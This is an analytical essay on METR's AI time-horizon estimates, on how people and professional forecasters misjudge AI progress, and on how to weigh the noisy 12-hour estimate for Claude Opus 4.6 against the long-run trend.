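A reader of Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes a related prediction in a comment. The reader expects that once AI can do tasks that take an expert a day, most people will hardly notice an increase to two days. Few people give AI whole days of work and check the results, so most would have little chance to see the difference.

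Some people misread the five hours as running time. METR addresses this mistake in the first entry of its FAQ, and Newsroom America cites MIT Technology Review as saying that people often misinterpreted the chart because its measures are complex. People who make this mistake may think the system is slow, or see nothing remarkable in a program that runs all afternoon. But they may also find the figure more impressive if they imagine an AI working unsupervised for hours, as Schrittwieser's phrase about working autonomously for a full day encourages them to do. The misunderstanding is well documented, but it could make people feel either more or less urgency.

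Everyday chat gives people little chance to see progress on long tasks, because most questions to a chatbot would take a knowledgeable person seconds or minutes to answer. To show how this affects a user's impression, the table uses METR's formula to compare Opus 4.5 with a model that has a one-hour horizon and a typical success curve (β = 0.86).

| Length of task for a person | Model with a one-hour horizon | Claude Opus 4.5 |
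|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 53% |

The formula is least reliable at the ends of the curve, so the exact 95% means little. But a user who gives the models only two-minute tasks could easily see no difference between two models whose horizons differ almost fivefold. Schrittwieser describes people who compare two successive models in conversation, notice little change and conclude that progress has stopped.

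Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) studied a similar effect with gambles in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. People who learned the odds by trying the gambles gave rare outcomes too little weight, partly because many had seldom or never seen those outcomes. People who read a description of the odds did not underweight them. Similarly, someone who rarely gives an AI a long task has seldom or never seen it succeed at one.

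Frequent releases also divide a large change into small ones. These are the successive record holders on METR's older tasks, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% horizon | Increase over the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 56 minutes | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 68% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 minutes | 16% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 27% |
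| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 minutes | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 289 minutes | 67% |

Three of the five steps were below 30%, and METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. Someone who dismissed each release had good statistical grounds for doing so, yet together the steps made the horizon five times as long. The reader who commented on Leicht's essay remembers that GPT-5 disappointed many people although its capabilities were roughly on trend.

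Weather research suggests that people also adjust their idea of normal. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used Twitter posts and found that people commented much less on unusual temperatures after a few years of them. People's sense of normal seemed to be based on the weather of roughly two to eight years before. AI users might adjust faster or slower, but if they compare each model only with the last one or two, they will miss most of the growth in the table.

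Finally, people may discount a new warning because they remember earlier ones that passed without clear harm. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. When it released the model that November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where more of the recent warnings had been false.

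It is reasonable to discount warnings somewhat when their source is often wrong. But a tornado warning expires within the hour, while many warnings about AI have no date, so people may count them as false when they could still come true. An alarm about GPT-2 that proved unnecessary is also weak evidence about a system that can do tasks thousands of times as long.

### People who reacted strongly

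*How do you measure an AI boom?*, in The Indian Express, describes the chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, who search it for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading. Any explanation of why people underreact has to allow for this group.

In *The weighing of evidence and the determinants of confidence* (1992), Griffin and Tversky offer an explanation for both reactions. They found that people respond mainly to how extreme evidence looks and too little to how much data supports it. This makes people overconfident when a striking result rests on a small sample, and underconfident when a modest result rests on a large one.

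The Opus 4.5 estimate was striking but rested on few long tasks. METR's long-run slope looks less dramatic, but it draws on six years of models and on tasks whose lengths differ by a factor of about 10,000. If people treat AI figures as Griffin and Tversky's participants treated other evidence, they will react too strongly to a record result and too weakly to the trend. According to METR's note, there is likewise little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

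Knowing the slope may not be enough either, judging by one commenter under *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*. In early 2022, the commenter projected that AI companies' spending would reach about 1% of the economy in three years. They say they believed the graphs at the time but did not feel them until later.

### The case for calm

A reader can also understand the five-hour figure and still not be alarmed by it. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a reply to the excitement over Mythos, Marcus argues that 50% success is a low bar and that the headline chart doesn't address reliability, which has always been generative AI's main weakness. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin likewise points out that task lengths are much shorter at 80% success, and doubts that METR's tasks resemble real work closely enough for even those figures to mean much.

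The value of a 50% chance of success depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a person gives Opus 4.5 a five-hour task, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the whole task themselves if the AI has failed. This takes three hours on average, which saves two. If checking takes two and a half hours, it saves nothing. Running the AI again seldom helps, because on most tasks its runs either all succeed or all fail. And an undetected mistake in something like a payment system may cost far more than the saved hours are worth.

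According to METR's note, some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. METR can't estimate a 99% horizon with its current tasks. It would need about 300 very different tasks in each length range, with fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon could come out as zero.

The five-hour figure also applies mainly to software. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio held for Opus 4.5, its horizon on such tasks would be three to seven minutes. Its sibling Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, according to METR's note.

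These are good reasons to doubt that Opus 4.5 could replace a programmer, let alone an office. They are weaker reasons to expect little change in the following years, because most of them concern the current level of capability, not its growth. Marcus says that the 80% curve has the same general shape as the 50% curve. The 80% horizon of 27 minutes is 3.4 doublings below the 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. It would reach today's 50% figure in two years at the long-run growth rate, or in 14 months if it doubled every four months. Marcus also notes that Mythos was not far off trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is an argument against a sudden jump but not against continued growth.

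The best evidence for a calm view of growth is that the 80% horizon did not rise with Opus 4.5. A month earlier, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had reached 32 minutes at 80% success, slightly more than the 27 minutes of Opus 4.5, although its 50% horizon was only 173 minutes. This single comparison may reflect noise or the two-parameter curve. If the 80% horizon stayed near half an hour over several more releases while the 50% horizon kept doubling, the gain in task length would be real but much less useful to anyone who needs reliable work.

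## What forecasters predicted for AI and what happened

Unlike the Swiss students, who had to estimate an epidemic's growth without a calculator, professional forecasters have calculators, past data and weeks to think, and some of them earn money for accuracy. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, started a contest to see how well such people could predict AI progress. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool.

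Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the outcomes. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the result was 68%. Both results were far in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures.

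The forecasters expected the MATH score to rise by more each year, to 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much. They did not predict the jump that came with Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which raised the record from 7% to 50% in one step. Its developers published the result on the day the first-year forecast came due. A day earlier, that forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The timing made the first-year error look worse, but it doesn't explain the second-year error. By June 2023 the record was 69.6%, more than three times the predicted 21%.

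Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecaster's range could be, which may explain some of the error. But Steinhardt also paid for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record whose software had no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would be above 50% even in 2026.

Before making his own forecasts for the second year, Steinhardt listed ways scores might improve, such as larger models, more training on mathematics and better step-by-step reasoning. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result was slightly below his median forecast and the MMLU result somewhat above it. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining two existing methods would already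 give 74.2%.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a larger tournament in 2022. The 169 participants included superforecasters, who have a strong record in general forecasting, and experts on subjects such as AI and climate. The table shows the probabilities they gave to AI results that later happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

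| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' first forecast for MATH was especially low. According to Steinhardt, they gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024, because they had not allowed for Minerva. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but not enough.

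Forecasters in the same tournament also greatly overestimated progress in some other technologies. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, 32 times the actual amount, and the climate experts' was 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. Forecasters who were generally unable to imagine fast growth would not have made these errors.

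Individual participants did no better overall than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. This is weaker support for trend extrapolation than it sounds, because many of the 38 questions with known outcomes concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

### A survey that mostly got 2025 right

Forecasters were much more accurate on the 2025 benchmarks. In an AI Digest survey, 421 people predicted results for the end of that year. They were not typical, since half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

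| Measure | Level at the time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
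| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and o3's reported results raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% and the SWE-bench record to about 72%. Respondents who answered later had an advantage because they had already seen a jump of the kind that Steinhardt's forecasters missed in 2022.

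On Cybench, some respondents noted that the test was hard but didn't extend its past trend. Others expected companies to withhold high scores that might bring scrutiny. On SWE-bench, some expected the score to keep climbing until almost every problem was solved, and this time their forecasts were too high.

The revenue forecasts were the furthest off, even though these respondents expected rapid progress. Many of them assumed revenue would grow two- or threefold in a year. Epoch AI also thinks the starting figure was out of date and should have been about $6.4 billion. But even threefold growth from there gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

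### The surveys of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to predict the longest 80% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

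The panel also estimated when a model would first reach eight hours at 80% success. Doubling times show the growth that both answers imply. The last column starts from each group's own forecast for the end of 2026 and gives a range because a model could reach eight hours early or late in the year named.

| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Doubling time until then | Median year for eight hours | Doubling time after 2026 |
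|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 2.4–3.2 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 0.8–1.7 years |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 7–8 years |

The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for 2026 almost exactly continued METR's long-run trend. They look low because the recent trend was steeper and because Mythos was a single large jump. They could still be right, but the experts' median would require the 80% horizon to grow only about 10% between 8 May and the end of the year.

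The forecasts for eight hours are much harder to reconcile with the trend. If the 3.4 hours that experts forecast for the end of 2026 kept doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027. The experts' median forecast for reaching eight hours is 2030, which requires growth to slow to about a quarter of that rate or less as soon as 2026 ends. Some experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, and the two medians may not describe any one person's view. But the pattern, which is strongest among the public, resembles the trend damping that psychologists find in the laboratory.

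Another of the institute's surveys included LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, and the median forecast was a score of 14%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the result used to judge the forecasts will be at least 33%. Forecasts also varied widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting 60% or more by 2030.

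### Ajeya Cotra's revision

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, came third among the 421 people in the survey for 2025. On 14 January 2026, she published forecasts for the end of 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon was 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above roughly 40 hours, although she doubted that METR could measure anything that long.

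Seven weeks later, on 5 March, Cotra guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the horizon would be over 100 hours. By then METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, half her median for December. She did not take that number literally, because the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She also looked at the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least once and four of them in all six runs. AI agents had also written a C compiler and done other precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, though not perfectly.

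Much of the error was already present in January. Cotra had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which turns five hours into 20, and then raised the result to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. In footnotes to the essay, published on Planned Obsolescence, she works out what other doubling times would have given and notes that she counted from the beginning of January, although Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 on 24 November. The last column below corrects the start date.

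| Doubling time | Basis | End of 2026, counting from 1 January | End of 2026, counting from 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's trend from 2019 to 2025 | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| 6 months | Cotra's rule of thumb | 20 hours | 23 hours |
| 118 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 3.5 months | 2025 alone | 54 hours | 68 hours |

Her revision from 24 hours to 100 is about 2.1 doublings. Using the slope of 2025 alone would have raised the January forecast from 24 hours to 54, which is 1.2 doublings. Correcting the start date adds another 0.3. The remaining 0.6 comes roughly from the new measurement, which put the horizon at 12 hours in February, when a doubling time of 3.5 months would have put it at 8. So more than half of her revision came from the slope, and she could have made that part before Opus 4.6.

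Unlike the students in the growth experiments, Cotra multiplied correctly. She also knew about the faster trend, but she used a memorised rule that gave too much weight to older data. She now thinks she would have done better to extrapolate from the previous year than from the previous seven. The drawback is that a slope fitted to one year depends on far fewer models.

No outcome has confirmed Cotra's new forecast either, because the tasks METR had in May could not have distinguished 24 hours from 100. Part of her reasoning also goes beyond the trend. She argues that months-long projects are easier to split into separate pieces than a day's work, so a system that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might manage much longer ones, though she expects this to work only partly. She kept her estimate of the chance that AI would take over all AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%, although she no longer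 saw a solid trend that ruled it out.

### Forecasts that were too high

Cotra had made the opposite mistake a year earlier, overestimating progress on nearly every benchmark in the AI Digest survey except FrontierMath. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also expected more progress in 2025 than occurred. At the start of the year, he thought it plausible that METR's 50% horizon would reach eight hours by August. To get there from o1's 39 minutes in December 2024, the horizon would have had to double slightly more often than every ten weeks. METR measured GPT-5, released in August, at 2 hours 17 minutes, which was 1.8 doublings short of eight hours.

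In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without the large jumps he had considered possible. Developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and trained several models much larger than GPT-4. He lowered his probability that AI could do all AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years.

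A reader asked under Greenblatt's essay whether Greenblatt was making too much of a single release. Results from the next nine months partly support the reader's doubt. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 3.6 hours on METR's newer tasks, so doubling every 170 days would give 7.5 hours in February 2026 and 11 hours in May. METR measured about 12 hours in February and at least 16 in May. The February gap is well within the measurement error, but the May gap is harder to dismiss. Greenblatt expected too much before GPT-5 and seems to have expected slightly too little afterwards.

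Some public predictions were much further off. *2025 in AI predictions* includes one that AI would score 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The best score was 37.2%. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected systems matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt explained why he was sceptical in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

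On Metaculus, the forecast dates for general AI moved later between 2025 and July 2026, even as METR's time horizons grew quickly. By July 2026, the site's users expected a "weakly general" system in August 2028 and the first fully general one in October 2032. Users can move a date later without being disappointed by progress. Someone who thinks AGI is five years away, and still thinks so a year later, has moved the date by a year without expecting a longer wait. The systems in these questions must also do more than long software tasks, so a user can accept METR's trend and still choose a later date.

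In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, moved their forecast dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026*. Kokotajlo's median forecast for when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this shift partly to METR's new task set and results from new models.

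Over a longer period, forecasts have mostly moved towards earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review that language models drafted and researchers at RAND checked, reports this shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. In one large survey, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year, to 2047. Nobody can yet score these forecasts, so the shift doesn't show that the earlier dates are more accurate.

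### Why the forecasts missed

Misjudged growth explains part of the record. Careful forecasters usually seem to choose a growth rate that is too low, rather than compound it incorrectly. Cotra used a rule based on seven years of data, and many respondents assumed that AI revenue would grow at half its actual rate or less. The panel's answers about eight-hour tasks come closest to the bias found in laboratory studies, because they imply a curve that flattens almost immediately.

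The MATH forecasters expected growth to speed up, but one new model then achieved nearly all the progress they had expected over four years, so a wrong growth rate doesn't explain their forecasts well. Scores on FrontierMath jumped similarly. Cotra registered her forecast for that benchmark about a week before OpenAI announced o3, one of the new reasoning models, and no trend in the earlier scores would have predicted a score of 24%.

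Forecasters who count only the improvements they can name will also usually predict too low a record, unless they overrate those improvements or the score is already near its ceiling. This is because an unforeseen method raises the record if it works and leaves it unchanged if it fails. In his second forecast, Steinhardt forgot that larger models would also learn from more data, and he concluded that he should leave room for improvements he had not listed.

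Selective memory is harder to rule out, since people may retell the surprising successes of AI more often than the predictions that failed. The best protection against this is to use complete sets of questions chosen in advance. The first year of Steinhardt's contest, the four AI questions in the tournament table and the five benchmarks in the survey for 2025 together give 13 results. Forecasters were too low on nine of them, too high on two and about right on two. The results are not independent, because MATH and MMLU appear twice, but nobody could have picked them afterwards for being surprising. The tendency to forecast too low was much weaker in 2025 than in the earlier contests.

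The 2026 results don't have this protection. A forecast of a record can be shown to be too low on any day before its deadline, but too high only at the deadline. The 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, the 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos and Cotra's revision all became news early, so they could only reveal underestimates. Any forecasts for the end of 2026 that were too high won't count as misses until 31 December.

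## The twelve-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 and the weight of one noisy point

On 20 February 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with a 50% time horizon of about 14.5 hours. Eleven days later it corrected a mistake in its statistical model, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower figure was twice the previous record, set by GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months before. Lee thinks the result did a lot to create the impression that AI progress was speeding up. He also quotes METR researcher David Rein, who warned on Twitter that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

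How far one noisy point should move a forecaster's existing trend line depends on how large the point's error is and whether the estimates for other models share that error.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so it left few failures to show the limit of its ability, and there is no data beyond about 30 hours to constrain the fitted curve. When METR resamples the tasks to calculate the interval, a sample that omits a few failures can move the 50% point far to the right. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that one task more or less could have changed the February estimate to 8 or 20 hours. METR (2026) called even the enlarged task set "nearly saturated" in its progress report for that month.

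The older task set had a similar weakness at shorter task lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the frontier moved from one hour to four during 2025, a range that contained only 14 tasks. Adding longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so a single human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to attempt one.

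The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where its staff had to guess, as they did for most of the longest tasks, 80% of the guesses fall within a factor of four. Recorded times for the longest tasks tend to be too high, because overestimates often put shorter tasks in that group. Some of the "20-hour" tasks a model solves may really be 10-hour tasks.

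The shape of the fitted curve also means that failing easy tasks can raise a strong model's estimated time horizon. METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable, which heavily penalizes any failure that the curve treats as nearly impossible. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success carries ten times the penalty of one where it predicts 50%. AI systems do occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the whole curve. For a strong model, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

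About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out lowers the estimate by 40%. Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks gave no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

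The table puts METR's alternatives side by side. The last column gives the distance from the corrected estimate in doublings.

| Version of the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | Difference in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| February estimate, before the correction | 14.5 hours | +0.3 |
| Corrected estimate | 12.0 hours | |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | about 10.5 hours | −0.2 |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours | −0.4 |
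| Same steepness of curve for every model | about 8.4 hours | −0.5 |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7.6 hours | −0.7 |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | −0.7 |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5.3 hours | −1.2 |

Every alternative analysis gives a lower figure than the corrected estimate. The version that uses the same steepness for every model also best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, which is a good reason to prefer it. But METR is very unsure about the noise adjustment, and says the right reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

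### Errors that move the level and errors that tilt the slope

An error shared by every model, such as one caused by testers who are slow at every task, shifts forecast dates by a fixed amount but leaves the slope right. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope. Suppose that METR's human times are correct up to about four hours and double the true times beyond that. GPT-4 keeps its horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 its 3.6 hours, but the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 6. Measured from GPT-4 in March 2023, the doubling time rises modestly, from 138 days to 158. Measured from GPT-5 in August 2025, it rises from 104 days to 243, turning an apparent speed-up into a slowdown.

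Tom Cunningham of METR raised this possibility about the apparent acceleration of 2025, according to METR's note on limitations. The later noise analysis gives his concern some support. Adjusting for noisy human times hardly changed the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, but it cut Opus 4.6's by about a third. So this error probably has little effect on the long-run slope, but it could distort the slope of the last few models.

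The mistake METR corrected in March had also exaggerated the growth trend. METR's software included a penalty on steep curves, a common way to avoid fitting noise, and it was strong enough to flatten every model's curve a little. A strong model succeeds at most tasks, so most of its data lie to the left of the 50% point, and flattening the curve moves that point further right. Most of a weak model's data lie to the right, so its 50% point moves left. The penalty therefore made strong models look stronger and weak ones weaker. Removing it lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by about a quarter of a doubling.

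### Why record-holders tend to read too high

METR fits its trend line only to frontier models. A model can count as frontier because it is better than its predecessors or because it got lucky with the tasks.

Suppose three companies release models with a true horizon of 10 hours, and each measurement has its own random error, typically half a doubling in either direction. On average, the highest of the three measurements will be about 13.4 hours, which is 0.42 doublings too high, and that model will set the new record. If a fourth model has a true horizon of 12 hours but is measured at 11 by chance, it won't make the list of records.

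The recent end of the line is likely to be more inflated than the older end, which would make the slope too steep. A constant upward bias would not change the slope, but this bias grows with the size of the error and with the number of models that could set the record, and METR's error bars have widened. With an error of 0.93 doublings instead of 0.5, the highest estimate among the three equal models would be about 17 hours.

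The effect is smaller in practice than in this example, because much of METR's error is shared across models and so doesn't change which model leads. The chart can also err in the other direction, because METR doesn't test every notable release. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, its tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without a time horizon. If one of them was ahead of the models METR had tested, the chart put the frontier too low.

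### Combining the measurement with the trend

A standard way to combine two uncertain estimates is to average them, weighting each by 1/s², where s is its standard error (the typical size of its random error). Because task lengths grow exponentially, the averaging works best on a log2 scale, where one unit is one doubling.

Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6 came out 73 days later. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. At that rate, the horizon should double 0.56 times in 73 days, which gives a prediction of 7.4 hours for Opus 4.6. Its measured horizon was 12 hours, 0.71 doublings above the prediction.

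METR's interval from 5.3 to 66 hours is 3.64 doublings wide. A 95% interval covers about 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error of the measurement is 0.93 doublings. For the trend's prediction, assume a standard error of half a doubling. The weights are then

- trend: 1/0.5² = 4
- measurement: 1/0.93² = 1.16

and the measurement gets 1.16/5.16, or 22%, of the total. The combined estimate moves 22% of the way from the trend to the measurement, to 2.88 + 0.22 × 0.71 = 3.04. That is 8.2 hours, with a 95% range of roughly 4.5 to 15.

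The measurement taken at face value puts AI three months ahead of the trend, compared with three weeks for the combined estimate. The March correction would hardly have mattered to a forecaster who used the combined estimate, since the February figure of 14.5 hours gives a combined estimate of 8.6 hours with the same weights.

This is an approximation, because METR's interval is lopsided, reaching 1.2 doublings below the measurement and 2.5 above it. The trend lies below the measurement, so the narrower lower side is arguably the relevant one, and using it alone raises the combined estimate to 9.0 hours.

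The assumed error of half a doubling is also a judgment. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 alone, on the enlarged task set, implies a standard error of 0.54 doublings, though some of that error affects both models equally and cancels out when they are compared. The table shows how the result changes with the assumed slope and with how much we trust it.

| Doubling time | Trend's prediction | Combined, trend error of ¼ doubling | Combined, ½ doubling | Combined, 1 doubling |
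|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 6.5 hours | 6.7 hours | 7.4 hours | 9.0 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 7.4 hours | 7.6 hours | 8.2 hours | 9.6 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 8.8 hours | 9.0 hours | 9.5 hours | 10.4 hours |

If the trend error is half a doubling, switching from the 131-day slope to the 89-day one adds 1.3 hours, more than the 0.8 hours the new measurement adds. A forecaster should therefore spend more effort on choosing the slope than on interpreting the latest point.

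Most of METR's own alternative analyses also give estimates between 7 and 9 hours. This is mildly reassuring, since the weighted average used none of them. But it isn't strong confirmation, because the same adjustments would probably lower the starting figure for Opus 4.5 too.

### When trusting the trend becomes underreaction

The averaging is only as accurate as the slope it assumes. Suppose progress speeds up from a doubling every 131 days to one every 89, but a forecaster keeps the old slope. A new model comes out every 73 days, and each time the forecaster moves the estimate 22% of the way towards the measurement. Even if the measurements are right on average, the estimate falls further behind with every release. After a year and five models, it is 0.65 doublings too low, or more than a third below the true horizon. The lag eventually settles at 0.9 doublings, which leaves the estimate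 at little more than half the true horizon.

No single release would reveal the problem. On average, the five measurements would exceed the forecasts by 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 doublings, all less than one standard error of the measurement. The forecaster could reasonably dismiss each gap as noise. The pattern of misses would reveal the mistake, because five measurements in a row would land above the forecasts only one time in 32 if the slope were right and the errors independent.

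Counting such runs takes some care. The next table gives a forecast for each model that held the record on METR's older tasks. The forecasts assume the seven-month doubling time METR published in March 2025 and use the dates when METR added the models to its chart. One column starts each forecast from the previous record, and the other starts them all from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes.

| Model | Measured | Forecast from the previous record | Forecast from Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
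|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 minutes | 58 | 58 |
| Grok 4 | 109 minutes | 128 | 79 |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 115 | 84 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 minutes | 194 | 118 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 191 | 130 |

Five successive forecasts, each made from the previous record, alternated between too low and too high, with three too low and two too high. The errors did not run in one direction, but this method tends to produce alternation because a reading that is too high by chance for one model inflates the forecast for the next. METR's evaluation report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also described that model as "on-trend".

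Forecasts that started from METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were too low all five times. These misses are less alarming than five independent ones would be, because all five forecasts share that starting point. If the estimate was too low by chance, every later model would beat its forecast even if the slope hadn't changed.

The size of the gap is more informative than the count. A bad starting point or a single jump in capability leaves a constant gap in doublings, while a steeper slope makes the gap grow. The gap was 0.7 doublings for o3 and 0.6 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months later, so until November 2025 there was little sign of a steeper slope. The gap then rose to 1.2 with Opus 4.5. On the newer tasks, the same calculation gives 1.0 for o3, 1.2 for Opus 4.5 and 2.1 for Opus 4.6.

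By February 2026, then, a forecaster still using the seven-month trend had good reason to give it up. The 131-day slope already allows for much of the growing gap, which makes it a safer base for the update above. But overestimated times for the longest tasks would produce a growing gap as well, and METR's chart alone can't separate the two explanations. Measures that don't depend on human times can help. Epoch AI found faster progress than a single straight line since 2023 on three of four measures, including its own index, and METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

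### Claude Mythos Preview

In May, METR published an estimate of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The estimate has no upper limit, central value or standard error, so it can't go into a weighted average. It can only rule out low values, and only roughly, because the bound comes from the same noisy tasks.

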